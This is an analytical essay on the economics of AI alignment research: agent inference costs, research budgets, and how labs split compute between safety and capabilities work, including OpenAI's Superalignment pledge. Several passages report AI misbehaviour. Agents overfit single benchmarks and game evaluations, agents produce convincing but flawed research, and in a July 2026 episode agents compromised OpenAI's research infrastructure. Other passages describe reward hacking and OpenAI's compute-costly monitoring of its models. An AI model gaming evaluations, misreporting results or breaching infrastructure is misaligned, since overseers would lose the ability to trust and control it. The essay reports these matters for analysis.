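A poor measure can be worse than none. To test how much their set of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same fault, it closed 2.0% and minus 11.9%, the latter meaning that it made the model worse. They then ran a similar test on jailbreaks, with three separate teams and 1,188 proposed methods, and the winners' gains again failed to carry over to benchmarks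 the agents had not used. A team with only one benchmark would have accepted these methods and recorded a low cost per result.

Most open questions in alignment have no trustworthy benchmark. Examples are whether a set of experiments justifies concluding that a model is safe to release, or whether a good result on a stand-in problem is any evidence about the real one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such work "fuzzy" and argue that agents could get it badly wrong without intending to deceive. They expect agents to produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, either in single results or in how they are combined into an overall judgement. They also expect people to find these errors harder to spot than errors in human work.

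If they are right, the cost formula leaves out the harm from flawed studies that a team accepts. Suppose a team accepts ten agent studies at $500 each and two of them are wrong. Each sound study then costs $625 instead of $500, which is a minor difference. But the team does not know which two are wrong, and if a company released an unsafe model because of one of them, the loss would have nothing to do with the price of tokens. The rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues were a less harmful kind of failure, because the reviewers could see that they were bad.

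Neither experiment tests this argument. Nobody has measured how often fuzzy alignment research by agents, or by people, contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues treat better measurement of this as an open research problem. The available methods for judging such work, such as splitting a hard question into parts that are easier to check, have unsolved problems and may not work once the agents are better than their judges.

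In the longer term, the April experiment aimed to find a way for weak supervisors to train strong models that works across many tasks, which developers could then use to train agents for fuzzy research. With only a half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4, that remains a hope for now. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without gaming them. If a fault is so new or rare that nobody has written a benchmark for it, agents have no score to improve, and the budget must first cover the time of the people who build one.

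## Working out what a team's compute budget buys

Most of the agent work described so far cost less than the researcher time it replaced, at least where a program could score the results. That doesn't establish whether a team can afford to use agents every day. The best public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure about its own research staff.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

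By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $600 of compute a day at API prices, half of a researcher's daily pay of $1,200. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or nearly six days' pay.

At API prices, the median researcher's agents pay for themselves if they save four hours of work a day, which seems achievable. The heavy user's agents would have to save about 47 hours a day. If OpenAI's serving costs are as small a share of its prices as Anthropic's were in early 2026, these thresholds fall to about 35 minutes and seven hours. Heavy use could therefore be worthwhile for a company that pays only for the chips but not for a customer who pays API prices.

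OpenAI did not report whether its heavy users got more done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday as research output, but the figure measures only how long the agents ran. He takes the more than tenfold gap between typical and heavy users as a sign that few people are comfortable directing many agents at once.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenAI's chart, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. A manager budgeting for a team of 200 at that rate would have set aside $700,000 for the year. At the August median, the team would spend it in six working days.

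### A year's budget for 200 people

OpenAI's safety staff are a convenient example of a large team. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who leads a four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases (Fortune, 2025), put their number at about 200 when he testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The live-blog post *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups he described, which include the alignment team but also people who write policy for the models' behaviour and people who run investigations.

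So only some of the 200 do alignment research, and the policy staff probably use fewer agents than a typical researcher. The number may also be out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI later broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

Over 250 working days, 200 people work 50,000 person-days. The cost depends on what one assumes about average use:

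| Assumption | Per person per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the median | $600 | $30 million |
| Lowest average that fits OpenAI's two figures | $940 | $47 million |
| Average if use follows a lognormal curve | $3,770 | $188 million |
| Everyone at the 90th percentile | $7,000 | $350 million |

The first row is too low for a team with habits like those of OpenAI's researchers, because a team's total depends on the average, and a few heavy users pull the average far above the median. The second row is a minimum. The top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600, so the average is at least $940 even if everyone else uses nothing. The third row assumes that use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is common for lopsided quantities, but the result depends heavily on the very largest users, and OpenAI published nothing about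 them.

Payroll for the same 200 people would be $60 million at $300 000 each, so inference would cost between half and almost six times as much as the staff. At Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue, the range in the table would drop to $4 million to $51 million.

A dollar budget also doesn't determine how much work the agents do. At OpenAI's rate of 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, the team would run 1.24 million agent-hours a year. That would cost about $5 million at the $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues estimated for their alignment agents, but even the $47 million minimum works out to about $38 per agent-hour. The difference may arise because OpenAI's researchers use more expensive models or longer sessions, or because its spending and runtime figures cover different days or people. Either way, a team that kept its sessions short could get far more agent time from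 the same budget.

### Comparing the bill with research compute

These sums are large for a team but small for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and all other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate. The estimates come from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections that December. The inference figure assumes a gross margin of 40%, but the prospectus later showed only 12% for the first half of that year. Serving customers may therefore have cost more than Epoch AI estimated, though this would not change the research compute figure.

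The $30 million budget is 0.7% of Anthropic's spending on research compute, and the $350 million budget is 8.5%. These percentages mix one company's usage in 2026 with another's spending in 2025, and list prices with costs, so they give only the order of magnitude.

No team gets the whole company's compute, however. A fairer measure is a developer's spending on research compute per dollar spent on staff. Epoch AI could calculate this for two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts before listing their shares. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Both therefore spent between $2.50 and $3 on research compute per dollar spent on staff.

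With a payroll of $60 million, the 200-person team would get $150 million to $180 million of compute on the same basis. If everyone used agents at the median rate, inference would take about a fifth of that. The $47 million minimum would take more than a quarter, and the lognormal estimate of $188 million would exceed the whole allocation, leaving nothing for experiments.

The published figures for OpenAI are shares, not dollar amounts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.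 Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its current size, but they think it is probably still small compared with salaries and experiments.

### Dividing an allocation between agents and experiments

A team with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between running agents and running the experiments that agents and people design. As in the choice between agents and people, the split is right when another dollar spent on either would add the same amount of progress.

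Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result that turns this into a rule about shares. Let R be research output, K the quantity of agent inference at price p_K, and E the quantity of experiment compute at price p_E. At the best split:

(∂R/∂K) ÷ p_K = (∂R/∂E) ÷ p_E

Multiplying out gives:

(p_K × K) ÷ (p_E × E) = ε_K ÷ ε_E

The team should split its spending between agent inference and experiment compute in proportion to ε_K and ε_E, the elasticities of output with respect to each.

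Suppose a team spends $400,000 on agents and $600,000 on experiments. Its researchers think that 10% more agent time would raise their output by 1%, and that 10% more experiment compute would raise it by 6%. The elasticities are 0.1 and 0.6, so experiments should get six times as much as agents, or about $857,000 against $143,000. The accuracy of this split depends on the researchers' guesses, and the elasticities would probably change as the money moved.

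Asking managers for their guesses is still a serious method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A controlled trial that gave teams random amounts of each would be better evidence, but it would be expensive. A company's current split between researchers and compute at least shows what its managers believe, since they would presumably move the money if they thought it would do more good elsewhere.

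### Why cheap thinking may add little

The best split shifts when agents get cheaper, and the direction depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a buyer who keeps costs as low as possible changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a constant-elasticity production function:

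F = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, E is experiment compute, L is the thinking done by people or agents, and γ is the weight on experiments. The function takes a weighted average of the two inputs, and σ sets how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when σ is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits the total. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ).

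Take σ = 0.5, where the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the formula simplifies to:

F = 1 ÷ (γ/E + (1 − γ)/L)

As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and F approaches E/γ. If experiments and thinking have equal weight, so that γ is 0.5, output can never more than double, however much thinking the team adds. The next table starts from an output of 1 and holds experiments constant:

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
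|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 1.0 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |

At σ = 0, every result requires its own experiment, so extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments. The last column uses one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

A team can do better than this by moving money. Suppose it has $1 million, splits it evenly between agents and experiments, and then the price of agents falls tenfold:

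| σ | Best spending on agents | Best spending on experiments | Output, from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $91,000 | $909,000 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | $240,000 | $760,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | $974,000 | $26,000 | 6.6 |

If thinking and experiments are complements, cheaper agents should take up less of the budget, because their main benefit is the money they free for experiments. At σ = 0, free agents would double this team's output, since it could afford twice as many experiments. The gain would be smaller for a team that already spends most of its money on experiments. METR's speedrun agents spent roughly 70 to 90% of their budgets on experiments, so free tokens would have let them run between 11% and 43% more.

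### The evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily substitute compute for staff should respond by buying far more compute per employee, so they compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

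Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Their second version counts experiments by how many the company could run at the scale of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

In this version, experiments may have to grow along with the models. The factor x measures how well a company can learn from smaller tests. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale give reliable answers, x is 1,000 and the same compute covers a thousand experiments instead of one. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers without running more large experiments adds nothing.

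So the answer depends almost entirely on how one counts experiments, and the data aren't enough to show which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this keeps the number of experiments constant across all companies and years, and they concede that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with nine times as much compute going to experiments as to training. Part of the gap must come from definitions, as the later estimate includes training runs for unreleased models among the experiments.

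The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Using only the data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but by their own definition it means that compute and labour are complements.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cunningham, which calls their findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They say small experiments may show little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and may get better at it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute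 could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves it out of its model.

OpenAI's own numbers fit the complements view slightly better. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as agent use rose sharply, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. But OpenAI's compute supply also grew over the period, which could explain the record without agents. Some evidence also goes against the complements view. One of METR's speedrun contributors said he was short of ideas, not compute, and the agents that used the most GPU time in *RSI Arena* did not produce better models.

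The disagreement is about whether AI agents can replace compute. Agents that only propose more experiments will run into a compute limit, but agents do replace compute if they find much smaller tests that give the same answer or rule out bad ideas before anyone tests them. An alignment team needs to know how large a model its own questions require, but it doesn't need to settle the disagreement for AI research in general.

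### Which alignment work needs the most compute

Theoretical work, such as trying to define what a safe system would be or to prove that a method of supervision works under stated assumptions, needs almost no experiment compute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions projects drawing on computational complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. An agent working on such problems uses little besides tokens, so cheaper tokens cut the bill almost in proportion. Checking usually limits how much of this work a team can do, because somebody has to follow the argument to find out whether it is right.

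Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text, needs a middling amount of compute when researchers use small open models, and one or a few GPUs are often enough. If a study takes 50 GPU-hours at $2 each, its compute costs $100, less than the cost of an hour of a researcher's time. The same is true of training small models to remove a known fault, as in Anthropic's August experiment.

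Training or altering a model close to the size that companies sell is at the other end. The table below uses the estimates for Chen and colleagues' runs on a small model and on a 72-billion-parameter one, plus an invented theory project:

| Work | Tokens | Experiment compute | Saving if tokens cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project | $1,000 | $0 | 90% |
| Fixing deception in a small model | $960 | $163 | 77% |
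| Fixing ten safety problems in a large open model | $8,064 | $32,256 | 18% |

The large-model run costs about 36 times as much as the small one, and it would still cost about $33,000 if token prices fell by 90%. A team doing this kind of work should care much more about its chip allocation than about the price of inference.

Results from small models do not always carry over to large ones. The method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 in April made no measurable difference there, though it had worked well on small models. A sensible compromise is to let agents search on small models, where an attempt costs a few dollars, and keep most of the budget for testing the best methods on large ones. With $100,000, a team could buy 20 small-model runs for about $22,000 and nearly two full runs on the 72-billion-parameter model with the rest. This split makes sense only if small-model results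 at least roughly predict large-model results, which a team can check by also testing some of the weaker methods at full scale.

Some questions allow no such shortcut because they are about a particular frontier model, such as whether it hides its intentions. Normally, only the model's developer can retrain it or look inside it. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and significant compute.

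### What researchers outside the companies can afford

Outside researchers pay API prices for tokens and market rates for GPUs, usually out of a grant. One of the largest funders is the Alignment Project, created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which brought the fund's total above £27 million. Projects typically get £50,000 to £1 million, and some also get access to compute and expert support.

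At the exchange rate that OpenAI used, the smallest of these grants is worth about $67,000 and the largest $1.34 million. The whole fund is worth about $36 million, a little more than the $30 million that 200 people would spend on inference in a year at the median rate of OpenAI's researchers.

If a grant paid for one researcher at $1,200 a day and $600 a day of inference, £50,000 would last 37 working days and £1 million would last three years. Academic salaries are often much lower. If the researcher cost $400 a day, £50,000 would last 67 days and 60% of it would go on inference. A large grant could therefore cover the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, but the same use would take up most of a small grant. Matching the 90th percentile would use up £50,000 in under ten days, even with no salary to pay.

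Few projects need to match either. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, with the discount for repeated text, a 100-step agent session costs about $6. Ten such sessions a day would cost $15,000 over a working year, leaving most of even the smallest grant unspent. Alternatively, £50,000 would pay for about 36 runs like the one on deception, at $1,850 each including scoring and monitoring, or 22 runs if a researcher also spent a day studying each winning method. It would pay for only one run on the large open model.

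Developers can also donate API credits, which cost them less than face value. At Anthropic's ratio, $1 million of credits would cost roughly $150,000 to serve, provided the company had spare capacity. Credits are worth as much as cash to a researcher who would have bought the tokens anyway, but they do not pay for GPU time or salaries. They help most with work that mainly uses tokens, such as literature reviews or first drafts of a proof, and help little with retraining a large model. Kirgis and colleagues had to give each of their agents a GPU allowance on top of its $3,000 of credit.

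OpenAI argues that large companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of exploratory and conceptual research, and that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. On compute alone, the first claim seems right. A theorist with $15,000 of tokens a year may lack very little that a company could supply. The scarcer resource is the time of people who can tell a good argument from one that only sounds plausible, and at $1,200 a day, $15,000 buys less than three weeks of it.

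## How companies divide compute between safety and capabilities research

A safety team inside an AI developer gets most of its chip time from the company's managers, who weigh its requests against other uses of the same chips. The price of that time to the team is therefore its opportunity cost.

### What a GPU-hour is worth to a manager

Suppose a manager has 1,000 GPU-hours to give out this week and receives requests for 1,300. Some of the requests are for capabilities experiments, which test ways to improve what models can do.

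| Request | GPU-hours | Value per GPU-hour, in the manager's view |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for the next model | 400 | $12 |
| Customers' use | 500 | $8 |
| Capabilities experiments | 300 | $7 |
| Safety study run by agents | 100 | $6 |

The safety study uses 100 GPU-hours, which cost $200 at $2 each. It does four hours of work for a researcher paid $150 an hour, so it saves $600, or $6 per GPU-hour, and easily passes the wage test. But the manager funds the projects with the highest value per GPU-hour first, and capabilities experiments worth $700 use up all 100 available GPU-hours. Running the study instead would produce $100 less value, so the manager rejects it.

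In general, the manager should grant a request that needs k GPU-hours and produces value v only if v ÷ k is higher than the value of the last GPU-hour the manager can fill, which is $7 here. Economists call that value the shadow price of compute. It can be far above the rental price because a company can't always get more chips at short notice. If this company could rent any number of chips at $4 an hour, the manager should grant all four requests. The shadow price is close to zero when chips would otherwise stand idle, as Prime Intellect's did before its speedrun agents used them.

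The ranking is only as accurate as the values in it. Companies know the value of customer use because they bill for it. The value of a capabilities experiment is a guess, but a successful one soon improves test scores and later sales. The value of a safety study is a guess about harm that may never happen, and the salary the study saves is a poor measure of that value. A study that stops the release of a dangerous model is worth far more than $600, while one that confirms what everybody already believed may be worth less. A manager who relies on the available numbers will probably undervalue safety research.

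Safety research also faces strong competition for compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's two top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it would not have enough compute for even those two. OpenAI had already given up video generation. A study that brings in no revenue has a weak claim to compute when even a product can lose it.

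A large training run needs many recent chips wired together, whereas a study of a small model can run on a few older chips that no other team is competing for. A company therefore gives up little by assigning old hardware to a safety team. This limits the team to questions that old hardware can answer, which may exclude questions about the newest models.

### Shares, budgets and requests

A company can promise a fixed share of its compute to safety research. Its safety team can then plan experiments and hire people years ahead, and outsiders can hold the company to its promise. But the company must choose the share before it knows how much good safety research there will be to use it on.

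Another method is to revise the budget at regular intervals. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, according to Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). Regular reviews let managers move chips to projects that are working, and let teams use their results to argue for more. But a three-month budget makes it hard to plan a year-long study, and a team that loses its advocate can lose its chips at the next review.

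Companies also decide individual requests for compute as they come in. OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, GPU capacity beyond their budget, for projects that came up between quarterly meetings. This approach helps with unexpected needs, such as investigating a fault found a week before a release. It also gives most power to whoever decides the requests, and people outside the company don't learn of refusals.

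A company can use these methods together. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI had a publicly announced share of compute, a quarterly budget and flex requests, and the share seems to have had little influence on the other two.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team meant to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

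The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

A few days later, Kahn reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, its budget had never come close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the line of work that Anthropic's agents took up in April 2026. But one source said the lack of compute kept the team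 from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five agreed with Leike that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. They thought that in Sutskever the team had lost the only person with enough standing in the company to argue for the team's chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

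OpenAI had not told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each of four years, or 1 or 2% at first, with most of the compute arriving in the last year. The South China Morning Post, like much of the press, reported in 2023 that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

These readings differ much more than they seem to, because AI companies' compute grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 GPUs in July 2023 and tripled that number every year. Over the four years it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 GPU-years of compute, or 4,000 in total.

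| Reading of the pledge | GPU-years in the first year | GPU-years over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company has | 20 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1% of it for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading of the pledge implies 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" are evidence against the reading in the first row, since they tie the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could have counted alignment work done outside the new team. But it said the new team's work would come on top of existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer, which makes those efforts harder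 to count towards the 20%.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and saying they favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on how to control future ones. Their reply suggests that OpenAI would rather spend its safety budget, including compute, on the next release than on a problem several years away.

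### Where the "1 to 2%" figure comes from

A more exact figure comes from a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with OpenAI's Superalignment team put its actual resources at between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. When the figure circulated in 2026, it was sometimes given as the share that OpenAI's safety teams get. It covers only the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, so it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI spends on safety today.

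A researcher on the team told the two reporters that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

The evidence that the team received much less than 20% is fairly good. Two sets of reporters reached the same conclusion two years apart, and Leike complained of shortages under his own name. The evidence for the 1 to 2% figure is weaker because it comes from four unnamed people, some of whom may also have spoken to Fortune, since the team was small. Quartz and other outlets covered the Fortune story, but Quartz added no sources of its own. OpenAI has not published a figure that would settle the matter.

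Farrow and Marantz's sources also gave a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what it had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled by the time the team broke up, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount. That would be far short of 20%, but closer to the 5% a year that the pledge could be read to mean.

Farrow and Marantz valued the pledged compute at potentially more than $1 billion. On that valuation, 1 to 2% of the same stock would be worth at least $50 million to $100 million. Spread over four years and 25 people, that is $500,000 to $1 million per person per year, well above the $300,000 that METR assumes for a junior researcher's pay. This could have seemed generous to a manager but severely limiting to a team planning to automate its whole field.

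### Where the chips went in August 2026

OpenAI's restrictions on its own models in the summer of 2026 are a rare measured case of how compute use changes when a company closes off one use of it. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service where training ran, then restored it under much stricter rules. The compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their set-ups.

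On August 7, early tests suggested that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined it to more secure environments. OpenAI reported that GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

Those three percentages imply that the other models started with about 2.9 times as much compute as the Astra class, since a 17.2% rise in their compute replaced 85% of the Astra class's 59.2% fall. Astra-class work therefore went from about 26% of these workloads to about 11%, while total compute fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that compute remains "valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive and naturally moves to other uses in the research organisation. It also mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for chips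 that the new rules had restricted.

This is to be expected when chips are scarce and managers have a queue of requests they turned down or postponed. The July episode went differently, apparently because the restrictions covered the environment that nearly all of this training used, so teams could not switch to another model. A rule that restricts one model does not affect the queue for the others.

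The numbers don't show how much of the moved compute went to safety, because OpenAI did not divide the increase in other models' work into safety and capabilities. The numbers also cover only one week and the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so they would not show whether chips moved between these workloads and customers. The compute behind the remaining 15% of the fall may have gone to one of those uses or to none.

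Some of the 59.2% may have come out of safety testing rather than capabilities work, because most of the Astra-class compute between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads into the new secure environments first, while a significant number of other workloads stayed on hold. That priority would have protected some of the testing, but OpenAI did not say how much.

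A rule that slows capabilities work does not by itself give alignment research more compute. Somebody has to assign the freed chips to alignment research before other teams take them.

### What the companies state now

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing how it divides its compute. In September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well they oversee their agents. It plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures, and it expects its own figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

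According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, and that AI-led research and development took about 12%. The two categories could overlap, since a study in which AI agents look for a way to fix deception in models would seem to belong to both.

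Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported the same disclosure differently, saying that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources go to safety monitoring, depending on the task. EconoTimes is more specific about the week and about what each percentage is a share of, so Scripps News probably merged two separate figures into a range.

Six per cent of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 would be about $246 million. That is about eight times the $30 million that 200 people would spend on inference in a year at the median rate of OpenAI's researchers, though the $246 million would also have to cover experiments. The six per cent is from one week of 2026 and is applied here to all of 2025, and a single week can easily be untypical.

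OpenAI's disclosures of August and September gave no such share, but they did include an estimate for one safety measure, the monitoring of its own models. Small detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The system covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said OpenAI would treat the cost as internal research spending and not pass it on to customers, but the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors.

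Because of that omission, the 20% can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. If a quarter of a company's research compute is monitored inference, a 20% monitoring overhead adds 5 GPU-hours to every 100, or slightly under 5% of the new total. By counting monitoring as safety compute, the company could report a safety share close to Anthropic's without doing any alignment research.

The compute used for monitoring rises automatically with the amount of work being monitored, and a manager who wants the work has to accept the monitoring. If the number of chips is fixed, a 20% overhead means that 100 GPUs can do only as much work as about 83 could without monitoring. Alignment studies aren't tied to other work in this way, so managers can cut them without stopping anything else.

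Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a comparable share. Even if it had, comparing the shares would be difficult because the companies would first have to agree on what counts as safety research.

### When one experiment serves both ends

Many experiments make models both safer and more capable. A model that games its tests is both a risk and bad at programming, so fixing reward hacking also improves the product. The 2023 announcement named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, as a current alignment technique, and it also helps make a chatbot worth paying for. If the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had worked, the company could have counted the trial as either safety or capabilities research.

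The reported safety share can differ several-fold depending on the counting rule. Suppose that out of every 100 GPU-hours, 4 go to work that helps only safety, 16 to work that helps both safety and capabilities, and 80 to work that helps only capabilities. A company that counts all work with a safety benefit reports 20%. It reports 12% if it splits the mixed work equally, and 4% if it counts only the pure safety work.

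In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose the strictest of these rules. They want AI companies to log every workload with its owner, its chips and the model or data involved, and to use both AI and people to classify each as capabilities or not. Any workload that improves capabilities would count as capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

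Their aim is to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, and the strict rule makes sense for that because a company could otherwise continue its capabilities work under another name. But if a safety team's best idea also made models more useful, the rule would stop counting that work as safety research. This gives a company under a safety quota a reason to prefer research with no practical benefit.

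Dean and Larsen concede that they can't give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. As a partial answer, they propose that the company describe a random sample of, say, 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities really served capabilities, a sample of 30 would miss all the mislabelled projects only about 4% of the time, provided that readers could recognise one from its description.

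They also think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown against a company determined to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their hypothetical disclosure, non-capabilities research takes 4% of compute. If the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than the share a safety pledge would measure. An audit like this could confirm that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, the change in their example, but could not tell whether it had raised its safety research from 4% to 6%.

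In the same example, most of the chips that capabilities research gives up in a deliberate slowdown go to serving customers. Capabilities research's share falls by 46 percentage points, while customers' share rises by 32, from 19% to 51%. The figures are invented, but serving customers is an obvious use for chips that research is not allowed to use.

### Reserving a share or leaving it to the managers

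Supporters of a single budget, with no separate allocation for safety, can argue that safety work is now part of building a model. OpenAI says it applies its alignment techniques across more stages of training and requires evidence of good behaviour throughout, so separating out the safety portion of such a training run would be arbitrary. A single budget can also respond faster than a quota. When OpenAI needed to test new safeguards in July, it used most of its Astra-class reinforcement learning for the testing for more than two weeks, and no sensible fixed share would have been that large.

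When safety and capabilities research share a single budget, safety work gets compute more easily if something valuable depends on it. If a $10 million training run can't resume until a set of tests is complete, much of the run's value depends on those tests, and a manager will find the chips for them. The Superalignment team was working on systems that did not yet exist, so no release depended on its results, and by most accounts it lost the competition for chips. A single budget will therefore tend to favour testing over long-term research, even if every manager cares about both.

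The argument for a reserved share is strongest for that long-term work. Nobody can put a reliable value on it, so ranking it by value per GPU-hour mostly means relying on the manager's guess. A reserve also protects a team if its advocate leaves, as Sutskever left the Superalignment team.

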